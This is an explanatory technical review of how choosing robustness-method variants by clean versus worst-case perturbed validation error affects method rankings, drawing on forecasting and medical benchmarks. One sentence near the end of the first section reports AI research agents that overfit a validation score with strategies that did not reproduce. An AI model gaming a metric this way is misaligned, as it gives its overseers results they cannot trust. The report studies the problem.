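# Choosing Variants of Robustness Methods by Clean or Worst-Case Perturbed Validation, and Whether the Conclusions Hold

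## Robustness methods, their variants and the role of validation data

A machine learning model is robust if its predictions stay accurate when its inputs differ from the ones it learned from, for example because a sensor fails, fog settles on a camera lens, or someone tampers with an image. Researchers compare methods for making models robust by training models with each one and measuring the error on damaged data. Every method has settings, and a research group may train dozens of versions of a method before picking one for the comparison. It picks using a validation score, computed on data kept out of training. This score is often the error on undamaged data, but it can also be the worst error across several kinds of damage. The two scores sometimes lead to different choices, in which case a conclusion such as "this method helps" may depend on the score as much as on the method.

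### Training, validation and test data

A training algorithm adjusts a neural network's parameters, often millions of numbers, to reduce the network's error on a *training set*. A large network can memorize its training examples, so low training error is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. Researchers therefore hold out two other sets of data. They compare fully or partly trained models on the *validation set* to decide, for example, how large the network should be and how long to train it. They use the *test set* only after making these decisions, and they publish the error measured on it.

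Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, train models to forecast air pollution, wind-turbine output, readings from electrical transformers and road traffic. They cut each record in time order: the first 60% for training, the next 20% for validation, the last 20% for testing. (A random split would let a model train on hours that come after the ones it has to forecast.)

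A development process can adapt to validation data even when no model trains on it. *Performance Analysis*, a course page from the French engineering school ESIEE, describes someone who trains hundreds of models, checks the validation score after each and keeps adjusting. Test data is compromised in the same way once its results guide development, which can happen even if the examples stay hidden and developers see only the scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) explains that a model chosen for its test score is no longer statistically independent of the test set, so the usual guarantees about test error stop applying directly.

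### Where variants come from

Hyperparameters are settings that must be chosen because training does not learn them. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, gives the maximum depth of a decision tree as an example. For neural networks, the artint.info textbook chapter *Improving Generalization* lists, among others, the number of layers, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters), the batch size (how many examples each step uses) and the number of epochs (passes through the training data). Robustness methods add more settings, usually including one for the strength of the perturbation applied during training.

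A single run with fixed settings produces many models, since the parameters change throughout training. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one moment, and researchers usually keep the one with the best validation score. Early stopping, which people often confuse with checkpointing, ends the run once the validation score has failed to improve for some number of epochs. Windmann and colleagues allow up to 200 epochs and stop after 10 without improvement. So researchers usually use validation data during each run to decide when to stop and which checkpoint to keep, and again afterwards to decide which run to use.

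A *variant* is one trained version of a method, with its particular hyperparameters, checkpoint and other settings. A method's *candidate pool* is the set of its variants available for selection. The *selection rule* is the validation score used to pick one variant from the pool, plus a tie-break for equal scores.

The pool of candidates can be large. Windmann and colleagues try up to 40 settings, drawn at random from a grid, for every combination of dataset, network type and method. Their main experiment took 2,236 training runs, from which they selected 164 models for the robustness test. The results cover only those 164, and a different selection rule might have led to others.

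### Perturbations, groups and domains

A perturbation is a change to an input that does not change the correct answer. Windmann and colleagues test models under eight perturbations that imitate sensor faults. In the noise scenario, their program adds random values to some of the sensor channels. In the missing-data scenario, it removes a stretch of up to about half the input window from every channel and fills the gap by repeating the last reading. The future value the model must forecast is unchanged, so any rise in error comes from the fault. Image corruptions such as blur, fog or heavy compression are also perturbations, since a blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat.

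Adversarial perturbations depend on the model being attacked. An attacker searches for the small change that most harms a particular model's performance, so two models will generally face different changes to the same image. Windmann and colleagues exclude such attacks from their test because they want fault mechanisms that do not depend on the model. "Worst case" can therefore mean either the worst item on a fixed list or the worst change that a search can find within some limit. The *worst-case perturbed validation error* uses the first meaning. It is the largest error over a fixed set of perturbations applied to held-out data, although the set can include an attack with a fixed procedure. The *clean validation error* is the error on the same held-out data, unperturbed.

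Group shift and domain shift change which examples appear without altering any individual example. Under group shift, the proportions of subgroups change, so a classifier that does well on average but badly on a small subgroup will make more errors where that subgroup is common. A domain is a source of data with its own probability distribution. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, mention medical systems trained on one hospital's records that fail at other hospitals.

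Perturbations are easy to validate against, because a program can perturb any validation set and compare each perturbed example with its clean original. Validating on the worst group requires group labels. If nobody has collected data from a domain, it has no matching validation set, and researchers can only guess which available data resembles it.

### The main kinds of robustness method

Adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks the current model at each training step, then trains it on the result. The attack computes how the model's loss, the training measure of error, changes with each input value, and shifts the input slightly in the direction that raises the loss. If the total change exceeds a fixed budget, usually written ε, PGD moves the input back to the nearest allowed point. After a few rounds, the training step updates the model's parameters using the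 perturbed input. When ε is zero, the procedure is ordinary training.

Augmentation skips the search and trains on examples transformed in ways that preserve the answer. Choosing the transformations means assuming that they do preserve it. ESIEE notes that a horizontal flip doesn't change the label of a shoe image but may ruin text. In Windmann and colleagues' version, the training faults come from seven families that are related to the eight test faults but distinct from them, so a good result has to reflect some transfer to faults not used in training.

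Ensembling combines the predictions of several models, most simply by averaging them, so that their individual mistakes partly cancel. It is a wrapper, a procedure applied around models after they are trained. Wrappers also come in variants because they have settings, such as the number and choice of models in an ensemble.

Ordinary training minimizes the average error, so a small group has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) addresses this by reweighting the groups or domains, giving more weight to those with larger errors.

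Input normalization rescales the input before it reaches the rest of the network. Reversible Instance Normalization (RevIN), a form used in forecasting, subtracts each sensor channel's mean over the recent window, divides by the standard deviation, and reverses both steps on the forecast. This helps when the level of a series drifts. It could make forecasts worse when a sensor sticks at one value, because the fault distorts the mean and standard deviation for the whole window.

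### Choosing a variant and ranking the methods

Comparing robustness methods involves two decisions that are easily confused. Raschka makes the general distinction between finding the best model that one learning algorithm can produce and finding the best algorithm, which require different techniques. In a robustness study, a researcher first uses validation data to pick one variant from each method's pool, then ranks the methods by the chosen variants' test errors. A common summary of the test results is the *method effect*, which is the method's test score minus the score of a paired baseline, the same kind of network without the method. When the score is an error, a negative effect means that the method helps.

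Test scores belong to specific variants of a method, so the rule for choosing a variant can affect how methods rank. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) confirms on four datasets that tuning alone can change the order of models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that people may credit an algorithm with differences that come from inconsistent tuning. They also call a domain generalization algorithm incomplete if it has no strategy for choosing its hyperparameters. The same view seems right for robustness methods in general. The claim that PGD training lowers the error under noise, for example, is incomplete without the rule used to choose the PGD variant.

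*When do complex-valued neural networks help?* (2026), a study from a neighboring field, shows how much the selection rule can matter. It compares networks that compute with complex numbers to ordinary real-valued ones. One rule takes the search trial on which the complex network validated best and evaluates the real networks on that same trial. The other rule uses each family's own best trial. The shared trial compares the families under common settings, while separate trials estimate the best performance each can reach with tuning. The study reports both results whenever the rule changes the interpretation.

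### A toy case

Suppose a candidate pool holds just two variants of one method, with these made-up validation errors:

| Variant | Clean | Noise | Missing data | Worst fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Clean validation picks A, by a hundredth. Worst-case validation picks B, by eleven hundredths.

Clean error underestimates error under noise by 0.22 for A but only 0.10 for B, so it is not a good guide for choosing between them. Raschka notes that a biased estimate does no harm in selection as long as the bias is the same for every candidate, because the ranking stays the same.

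Either pick can be reasonable. If noise were the only fault and affected a share *p* of inputs, A's average error would be 0.30 + 0.22*p* and B's would be 0.31 + 0.10*p*. B therefore has the lower average error when *p* is above 1/12, or about 8% of inputs. Someone with very reliable sensors could sensibly keep A, unless a single bad failure would be intolerable.

Suppose the paired baseline has a worst-fault error of 0.46 and the chosen variant of a rival method has 0.44, and assume for simplicity that test errors equal validation errors. If variant A represents the method, the method effect is 0.52 − 0.46 = +0.06, so the method does harm and ranks last of the three. If variant B represents it, the effect is 0.41 − 0.46 = −0.05, so the method helps and ranks first. The reversal comes only from the choice of variant, since no model was retrained. A rival changes places with the method only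 if its error is between 0.41 and 0.52. A rival at 0.60 would lose to both variants, and one at 0.35 would beat both. A selection rule can therefore change which variant is picked, and even the size of the benefit, without changing the ranking.

Researchers disagree about whether to select on clean or perturbed validation error. Windmann and colleagues select on clean error because they want to know which methods stay robust when the type and severity of the fault are unknown in advance. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark of models under sensor failure, instead tunes on a score that also rewards stability under a few corruptions, because tuning the PGD budget on clean error alone would tend to shrink it until little of the adversarial training was left. Similarly, *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (2025) proposes choosing clinical models by their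 combined scores on several noisy copies of the validation set. The objection to clean selection is strongest for methods like PGD training, where one setting can switch the method off. But a perturbed score depends on a guess about which faults matter, and it has an advantage only if that guess is roughly right.

The toy numbers show only that a reversal can happen. For real candidate pools, we still need to know how often the two rules pick different variants and, when they do, whether the rankings hold and whether a method that helped under one rule still helps under the other. We also need to know whether people or an automated search can game or overfit the worst-case score too. There is already some reason to worry about this. In the stress tests of *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), AI research agents that had access to individual validation examples and were told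 to push the score hard found strategies that did not reproduce without access to that validation set.

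## Defining the clean and the worst-case validation score

A selection rule has to reduce each variant to one number. Write f for a variant, xᵢ and yᵢ for the i-th of n validation inputs and its correct answer, and ℓ for the loss on a single example, such as the squared error of a forecast. P is a list of K perturbations. C(f) is the clean validation error, and E(f, p) is the error after perturbation p has changed every input:

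C(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ), yᵢ )

E(f, p) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( f(p(xᵢ)), yᵢ )

The usual scores all combine these numbers.

| Score | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| Clean error | C(f) |
| Mean perturbed error | M(f) = (1/K) Σₚ E(f, p) |
| Worst-case error | W(f) = maxₚ E(f, p) |
| Worst degradation ratio | R(f) = W(f) / C(f) |
| Capped worst-case error | W(f), but only for variants with C(f) ≤ (1 + t) · C* |

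C* is the lowest clean error in the candidate pool, and t is the loss of clean accuracy that the user will tolerate. In the toy case above, variant A had a clean error of 0.30 and variant B had 0.31. If t is 5%, B is eligible and is selected for its lower worst-case error. If t is 2%, B is excluded, which leaves A.

### What the scores assume and what they cost

Suppose a share q₀ of inputs in deployment arrives clean and a share qₚ arrives with perturbation p. The average error is then q₀C(f) + Σₚ qₚE(f, p), and anyone who knew the shares could minimize it directly. Selecting on clean error amounts to setting q₀ to 1, while selecting on mean perturbed error sets q₀ to 0 and treats every listed perturbation as equally common, which people rarely believe about their sensors.

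Worst-case error suits a user who does not know the shares at all. A weighted average is never larger than its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is on it. So W(f) is the highest average error that any mixture of the listed faults could produce, provided faults don't lower the error. This bound is the same however rare the worst fault is. It covers two simultaneous faults only if their combination is on the list, and Windmann and colleagues inject their faults one at a time.

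The ratio measures sensitivity but not the level of error, so using it assumes that something else already keeps clean error low. The cap makes this requirement explicit. It suits a system that runs under normal conditions most of the time and whose owner has a known limit on how much accuracy they will give up under those conditions.

The clean score takes n predictions per variant, and the perturbed scores take K times n more. Computing the mean, the maximum and the ratio requires no further predictions and no retraining. Windmann and colleagues spent about 624 GPU-hours on their 2,236 training runs and at least 17 on testing the 164 selected models under eight faults, or roughly a tenth of a GPU-hour per tested model. At that rate, scoring every trained variant would take about 230 GPU-hours, more than a third of the training time. Using their validation sample of 3,000 windows, rather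 than the 10,000 in the test, would reduce this to perhaps 70.

Adversarial attacks take more computation than corruptions. A program can corrupt the validation inputs once, store them and reuse them for every variant, but it has to run an attack separately against each model, computing a gradient at every step.

### Absolute error against the ratio

For a single model, the ratio and the absolute error always agree on which fault is worst, because the clean error in the denominator is the same for every fault. They can disagree about which model is better. The Traffic dataset, which holds hourly road occupancy from 862 freeway sensors, gives a clear case. These are five of the seven forecasters that Windmann and colleagues tested on it, with squared errors on standardized data:

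| Forecaster | Clean error | Worst ratio | Worst-case error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PatchTST (a transformer) | 0.453 | 1.676 | 0.759 |
| ModernTCN (a convolutional network) | 0.575 | 1.265 | 0.728 |
| DLinear (a linear model) | 0.684 | 1.177 | 0.806 |
| Chronos-2 (pretrained, not trained on this data) | 0.602 | 1.911 | 1.150 |
| Seasonal naive (repeats the last 24 hours) | 1.270 | 1.210 | 1.537 |

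PatchTST has the lowest clean error, ModernTCN has the lowest worst-case error, and DLinear has the best ratio of the two. The seasonal naive forecaster ranks second by ratio, yet its worst-case error is about twice PatchTST's, and even its clean error is higher than PatchTST's worst-case error.

The naive forecaster is almost as sensitive as PatchTST in absolute terms. Missing data, the worst fault for both models, adds 0.267 to the naive forecaster's error and 0.306 to PatchTST's. The ratios differ mostly because the naive forecaster's clean error is 1.270 and PatchTST's is 0.453. If the naive forecaster had PatchTST's clean error but kept its own added error, its ratio would be about 1.59.

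A model f with a better ratio than g still has the higher worst-case error whenever C(f)/C(g) is larger than R(g)/R(f). For the naive forecaster and PatchTST, these values are 2.80 and 1.39. The ratio and the worst-case error therefore rarely conflict when the variants in a pool have almost equal clean errors, but they conflict easily when one setting, such as the strength of adversarial training, changes clean error a lot.

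The extreme case is a model that always outputs the same value. Input faults can't change its output, so its ratio is exactly 1, lower than any in the table. Boldyrev, Ratnikov and Sheveley (2025) define robustness differently in *Approach to Finding a Robust Deep Learning Model*, but they warn that a constant model also counts as robust under their definition, however useless its predictions.

The choice of score can change the sign of a method's effect even when the models are the same. On Traffic, PGD training raised the worst ratio by 0.023 on average over five architectures but lowered worst-case error by 0.016. The ratio rose because clean error, its denominator, also fell, by 0.020. Someone reading only the ratio would conclude that PGD does harm on Traffic, although it improved forecasts both with and without faults.

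Windmann and colleagues keep the ratio as their measure of robustness because a model can have low error under faults merely by having low error everywhere, and dividing by clean error removes that advantage. For deployment decisions, though, they give priority to the absolute error. That seems right for selection as well, since the absolute error is what affects users. The ratio is more useful for diagnosis after the choice, or as a selection score when a cap on clean error already rules out the poor models.

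### Choices inside the score

"The worst-case error" is still ambiguous until someone fixes the faults, their strength and the order of averaging.

**Which perturbations.** Adding a fault to P can raise W(f) but never lower it, and a fault that is never the worst has no effect. In the forecasting benchmark, a fault that speeds up part of the recorded history was not the worst for any model in 84 architecture results and 168 comparisons of a method with its baseline, so deleting it would not change any worst-case score. A mean, by contrast, depends on every fault. Averaging the scores under only the few worst faults is a compromise between the worst case and the mean.

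A maximum over different kinds of fault also depends on how strong the designer makes each one relative to the others. At full strength, the benchmark's noise has a standard deviation of 1 on standardized inputs, its constant offset is 0.75 and its one-step spike is 7.5. Windmann and colleagues chose these limits for stress testing and comparability, not to reflect how often such faults occur in the field. Doubling only the spike could make the score depend on spikes alone.

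The benchmark draws a fault severity between 0 and 1 uniformly for each window. For most faults, higher severity also affects more channels, up to half of them. The program averages the error over these draws, then takes the maximum over faults. Testing only at full severity would miss differences at lower severities, since two models can reach the same error at full severity even though one starts to fail at a much lower severity. It would also make the result depend heavily on where the designer set the upper limit.

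The results depend partly on how severity is weighted. Windmann and colleagues retested the same models, without retraining or reselecting any, using draws that favor mild faults, so that mean severity fell from a half to a third. The model with the lowest ratio stayed the same on all four datasets, but the model with the lowest worst-case error changed on two. The margin was about 0.001 on one of them and larger on Traffic, where PatchTST overtook ModernTCN with a worst-case error of 0.624 against 0.666. Of 24 average method effects, 5 changed sign.

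**Where the maximum goes.** The score W(f) averages over examples and then takes the worst fault. One can also take the worst fault for each example and then average:

W′(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₚ ℓ( f(p(xᵢ)), yᵢ )

W′(f) is never smaller than W(f), and the two can rank variants differently. For example, with two validation windows and two faults, noise and missing data, suppose one variant has a loss of 1.0 under noise and 0.2 under missing data on one window, and the reverse on the other. Each fault's loss averages 0.6 across the windows, so W is 0.6, but the worst loss on each window is 1.0, so W′ is 1.0. If a second variant has a loss of 0.7 everywhere, both its scores are 0.7, so choosing the lowest W selects the first variant while choosing the lowest W′ selects the second.

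The per-example version suits attacks, because an attacker can look at an input before deciding how to damage it. Sensor faults aren't chosen to match the hour's traffic, so the version that averages first is more natural for them. The per-example maximum also has a drawback when severity is random, because it tends to select whichever fault drew the highest severity and keeps rising with more draws.

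**Sampling.** Random faults add noise to perturbed scores. When Windmann and colleagues kept the models fixed and redrew the test windows and faults five times, worst-case error on the Beijing air-quality data moved by 0.016 on average, even with 10,000 windows. The worst fault changed for three of the seven forecasters. It therefore makes sense to test every variant in a pool on the same perturbed inputs, so that none is chosen because it received milder faults.

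Exact ties are rare with squared errors, where a fixed order settles them, but common with counts, since accuracy on 15 patients can take only 16 values. Near-ties matter in both settings. One remedy is the one-standard-error rule, which treats every variant within one standard error of the best as tied and uses a second score to choose among them. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) tests a rule of this form for data with noisy labels. The rule applies the one-standard-error criterion to a corrected holdout error, then picks the remaining candidate with the lowest value of another measure.

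With worst-case error as the second score, this becomes the capped rule with a principled tolerance. The best clean error on the Beijing data was 0.281, with a 95% interval from 0.263 to 0.301, which implies a standard error of about 0.01, or 3 to 4% of the error. On Traffic, the standard error is only about 0.3% of the error. A fixed cap of 3% would therefore treat some variants as tied on Traffic even though their clean errors are clearly different. That may still be the right choice, but it means deciding to give up some clean accuracy for robustness.

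### The Perturbation Validation Framework

*Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* describes a complete procedure for small clinical datasets, where many models reach similar scores while relying on different features. It changes only the validation data:

1. Train all the candidate models and set aside a validation set of n patients.
2. Make k noisy copies of each patient. Numeric features receive Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and categorical features switch to another category with a set probability. Diagnoses stay unchanged.
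3. Repeat this M times, which gives M perturbed validation sets of kn patients each.
4. Score every candidate on every set, using any metric.
5. Summarize each candidate's M scores by their 25th percentile and pick the candidate with the highest value.

In the experiments, k is 7 and M is 100, so each candidate makes 700 predictions per patient instead of one. This takes about a second for these simple models.

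The 25th percentile is a cautious summary, but the procedure is not a worst-case rule in the sense of W(f). All M sets come from the same noise recipe, so their scores differ only by chance. The paper's convergence proof shows that, with enough copies and patients, a model's scores all approach its performance under that noise, so the percentile, mean and minimum coincide. Taking a low percentile penalizes models whose scores vary by chance in small samples, which matters for small cohorts, but it doesn't protect against kinds of damage that the recipe leaves out.

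Each simulated dataset has 50 or 100 patients and five features, two of which carry the signal. The candidates are ten logistic regressions, one for each pair of features, and a selection rule succeeds if it picks the pair that carries the signal. Besides F1 and accuracy, the experiments use Intervention Efficiency, which assumes that a clinic can treat only a fixed share of patients. It is the number of true cases the clinic reaches by following the model divided by the number it would reach by choosing patients at random. When that share was 10% or 30%, the framework beat ordinary validation in about 90% of 180 configurations, with 5,000 datasets in each.

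The margins are much less striking than the 90%. With 50 patients and poorly separated classes, the framework at its best noise level found the right pair 42 to 65 more times in 5,000, or about one percentage point. Some of that advantage also appeared at a σ of one millionth. Noise that small can change a prediction only for a patient almost exactly on the decision boundary, so it hardly tests robustness. Those validation sets hold 15 patients, about three of them positive, so ties between candidates are likely. A difference in how the two procedures break ties could produce a gap this size.

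The experiments on real data use records of 569 breast cancer patients and 668 cervical cancer patients, divided into groups of 100 to imitate small studies. Each group is split into training and validation data in five different ways, and each split yields a pool of 100 shallow decision trees. The remaining patients serve as an external test. With capacity to treat 10% of patients, the framework chose a better tree than ordinary validation in 18 of 30 cervical cancer cases, a worse one in 8, and tied in 4. For breast cancer, it chose a better tree in 13 of 25 cases, a worse one in 5, and tied in 7. When the clinic could treat half the patients or more, each method chose the better tree in 10 breast cancer cases.

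These results use whichever of ten noise levels gave the largest advantage on the external test patients. This oracle selection, with 25 or 30 comparisons per level, can easily overstate the method's advantage. The best level also varied widely, from a millionth for F1 on the cervical data to 0.2 or 0.3 on the breast data, and at some other levels the advantage vanished or reversed. A hospital would have to set σ without seeing the external patients, and the experiments don't show how well the framework works in that case. Knowing the instruments' actual measurement error would help, and the paper suggests using such information to develop the noise settings.

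### Selecting over repeated trainings

Boldyrev and colleagues instead call a model robust if it reaches similar losses regardless of its training sample and random initial weights. They add no faults to the evaluation inputs. Their "model" is an architecture with its hyperparameters, so it is closer to a recipe for making variants than to one trained variant.

The two tasks are to estimate a photon's energy and its position from the signals in a 15 by 15 grid of detector cells. For each task, the search starts with 6,912 combinations of small network designs and settings. Each round trains one network per remaining combination, with newly initialized weights, on a new sample of 32,000 examples, then updates a summary of each combination's losses and removes the worst combinations. For energy, the first round removes every combination more than 20% worse than a simple physics formula, and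 each later round removes the half with the highest mean loss. After twelve rounds, one combination remains.

The search saves trainings because a few are enough to show that a recipe is unstable, although confirming that one is stable takes many. It used 41,567 trainings, including 50 further trainings for each of two finalists. Training all 6,912 combinations 50 times each would have taken 345,600, more than eight times as many.

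The algorithm works with any summary of the losses, and Boldyrev and colleagues compare six, including the mean, median, minimum and maximum. They plot the fraction of models that pass each criterion as the loss threshold changes. The fewest models pass under the maximum, which follows from arithmetic because the maximum of a set of losses is never below its mean or median. We can't tell from the plot whether the maximum would have led to a different final choice, because the search ran only with the mean.

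They also point out that the maximum can miss failures that are rare relative to the number of trainings. If a recipe fails badly in one training out of twenty, the chance of seeing no failure in 12 trainings is 0.95¹², or about 54%. After 50 trainings it is about 8%. A worst case over random repetitions is therefore a weaker guarantee than a worst case over a fixed list of faults, where the program checks every item.

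The selected energy model varied less between training runs than two models from a standard automated search, whose best runs were equally good. It varied more than the physics formula, but its average loss was lower at the larger training sizes.

Early elimination can also reduce the computation needed for W(f). A maximum can only rise as the program tests more faults, so once a variant's error under one fault exceeds another variant's complete worst-case error, that variant cannot be selected, and the program can skip its remaining faults. Testing the most damaging faults first removes weak variants soonest. With stored inputs and a fixed list of faults, this shortcut selects the same variant as the full calculation. It doesn't work for the mean, because a good result on a later fault can make up for a bad one.

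## Why the two scores pick different variants

Clean and worst-case validation pick different variants when the variant with the lowest clean error does not have the lowest worst-case error. How often this happens depends on how strongly the two scores correlate across the candidates, how many candidates there are, and how much the best candidates' scores differ.

### The chance of disagreement

For two variants A and B, let X be A's clean error minus B's, and let Z be A's worst-case error minus B's. The two rules disagree when X and Z have opposite signs. If X and Z are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation r, the probability of this is

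P(disagree) = arccos(r) / π

A mean of zero makes sense when A and B are drawn at random from the same pool, since neither is expected to do better. In that case, r is also the correlation between clean and worst-case error across the pool.

The formula has a geometric derivation. We can scale X and Z to have standard deviation 1 without changing their signs. Then Z = rX + √(1 − r²)·Y, where Y is a standard normal variable independent of X. The point (X, Y) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. X and Z each change sign across a line through the origin, and the two lines meet at an angle of arccos(r). The signs differ in two opposite wedges of that angle, so they differ with probability 2·arccos(r)/(2π) = arccos(r)/π.

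The two rules therefore pick different variants about 14% of the time at r = 0.9, 33% at r = 0.5 and 50% at r = 0. When r is negative, they pick different variants more often than the same one.

The rules disagree more often in larger pools, because they agree only when one variant beats all the others on both scores. At r = 0, the chance of this in a pool of N variants is 1/N, so with 40 variants the rules disagree 97.5% of the time. Even at r = 0.9, numerical integration of the same model shows that they disagree in a little over a third of pools of ten and nearly half of pools of forty. A large pool usually has several variants with similar scores near the top, and a small difference in worst-case error can reorder them. In the forecasting benchmark, where each search tried up to 40 settings, Windmann and colleagues found that a worst-case score changed the selection in 18 of 28 searches.

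Even when the two scores often pick different variants, the difference in worst-case error can be small. In the normal model, a variant whose clean error is c standard deviations below the pool average has a worst-case error that is, on average, rc standard deviations below average. The best of 40 draws is about 2.16 standard deviations below average. Worst-case selection therefore lowers worst-case error by 2.16 standard deviations, while clean selection lowers it by 2.16r, which is 1.94 at r = 0.9 and 1.08 at r = 0.5. So at r = 0.9 the rules often pick different variants, but clean selection leaves worst-case error only about 0.22 standard deviations higher. The difference can be larger in real pools, because a few variants may be far more fragile than a normal distribution would suggest.

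### A near tie in the forecasting benchmark

Windmann and colleagues repeated their training and hyperparameter search with three random seeds. On the Beijing air-quality data, the selected PatchTST models had worst degradation ratios of 1.376, 3.460 and 1.347, although their clean errors were all between 0.330 and 0.338. To investigate, the researchers went back to the seed that produced the 3.460 and tested the 14 configurations whose clean validation loss was within 3% of the best. Seven of them are shown here:

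| Rank on clean validation | Gap to best | Clean test error | Worst ratio | Worst-case error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 0.333 | 3.460 | 1.154 |
| 2 | 0.72% | 0.342 | 1.332 | 0.456 |
| 3 | 0.80% | 0.336 | 1.742 | 0.586 |
| 4 | 0.94% | 0.334 | 1.315 | 0.440 |
| 5 | 0.95% | 0.328 | 1.371 | 0.450 |
| 8 | 2.23% | 0.340 | 1.284 | 0.436 |
| 14 | 2.85% | 0.344 | 2.421 | 0.832 |

The ratios of the 14 configurations range from 1.284 to 3.460, and clean validation selected the configuration with the worst ratio. The runner-up's validation loss was less than 1% higher, but its worst-case error was well under half that of the selected configuration.

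Four of the 14 configurations combine an embedding width of 128 (the size of the network's internal vectors) with a learning rate of 0.001. A one-step spike is the worst fault for these four, and their ratios average 2.388. Noise is the worst fault for the other ten, whose ratios average 1.332. The two groups have almost the same mean clean test error, 0.340 and 0.336. A configuration with the same width but a lower learning rate has a ratio of 1.358, which suggests that the combination matters, though other settings also differ.

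The capped rule from the previous section would probably have prevented this. With a tolerance of 1%, the first five configurations are eligible. If errors under faults are similar on validation and test data, the rule picks the fourth, which has a worst-case error of 0.440 and a clean error only 0.001 higher than that of the configuration chosen by clean validation.

This was an exploratory look at one seed, one dataset and one architecture, and effects this large were unusual. In 18 of 20 combinations of dataset and retrained architecture, the ratio varied by at most 0.118 across the three seeds. PatchTST is also a baseline here, not a robustness method, but a baseline from an unlucky seed makes the methods compared with it look good. At this seed, fault augmentation lowered PatchTST's ratio by 1.015, from 3.460 to 2.445, while its average effect on the other four architectures was −0.018.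 Even with augmentation, this PatchTST model was still far more fragile than the plain PatchTST models from the other two seeds.

### Many models with the same clean accuracy

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described this problem in general terms in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave very differently on data from other distributions. Clean accuracy and robustness need not conflict, since one of the models may be good at both, but its clean score doesn't distinguish it from the others.

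They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from a single checkpoint pretrained on 300 million images. They then tested all 80 models on ImageNet images corrupted at the highest intensity and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies in parentheses.

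| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast change | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness change | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

For both networks, every 95% interval for the correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under a corruption included zero. If the correlation is zero, the copy with higher clean accuracy is also the better one under corruption only half the time. With only 50 or 30 copies of each network, a modest correlation could have gone undetected. Clean accuracy did show some relationship with ObjectNet accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.22 for ResNet-50 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.47) and 0.47 for BiT (0.13 to 0.71). Even at 0.47, choosing by clean accuracy and choosing by ObjectNet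 accuracy would disagree on about a third of pairs of copies.

The copies also differed in clean accuracy by about as much as D'Amour and colleagues would expect if the models were equally good and their errors were random. On ObjectNet, the differences were too large to be explained by chance. Choosing by clean accuracy here therefore mostly means choosing on random differences, even though some copies really are better than others on unfamiliar photographs.

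Correlations between one corruption and another were just as hard to distinguish from zero. Good accuracy under pixelation is therefore not good evidence that a copy will handle contrast changes well, and a worst-case validation score can be trusted only for the corruptions it includes. Even an included corruption may have little influence on the score. ResNet-50's accuracy varied most under pixelation, but contrast changes and motion blur lowered it more than pixelation did, so a worst-case score over these four corruptions would rarely depend on pixelation.

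Medical images showed the same pattern. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease, which differed only in their random initialization at fine-tuning, varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. The unfamiliar camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test set, but the variation was still greater after accounting for sample size (p = 0.007).

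### Accuracy on the line

A year later, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) reported what looks like the opposite result in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's clean accuracy, measured on data like its training data, against its accuracy on shifted data. Both axes used the probit scale, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%. On many datasets the models fell almost exactly on a line. Shifted accuracy was well below clean accuracy, but clean accuracy predicted it closely.

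The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. The last column uses the disagreement formula with r = √R², so it applies to two models drawn at random from the whole collection.

| Training data and shift | R² | Implied disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), newly collected test set | 0.997 | 2% |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 0.990 | 3% |
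| Satellite images, later years and worst region | 0.984 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, brightness change | 0.940 | 8% |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras, no pretraining | 0.536 | 24% |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 0.44 | 27% |

Changing hyperparameters, training time or the amount of training data moved models only along the line. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 and its newly collected test set, R² was 0.99 in each case.

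The range of clean accuracy explains much of the difference between these findings and those of D'Amour and colleagues. Miller and colleagues compared weak models with strong ones, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared copies whose clean accuracies differed by about a tenth of a percentage point. At an R² of 0.99, the scatter around the line is about a tenth as large as the variation along it. If a pool covers a tenth of the original range with the same scatter, R² falls to about 0.5, and the two rules pick different variants in 25% of random pairs. At a thirtieth of the range, they pick different variants in 40%. Tuning usually ends with a choice among the best few variants, which have similar clean accuracy, so a strong correlation across a large collection of models is weak evidence that the two rules will pick the same final variant.

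Miller and colleagues also found shifts for which even a wide range was not enough. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer metastases, the shifted test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

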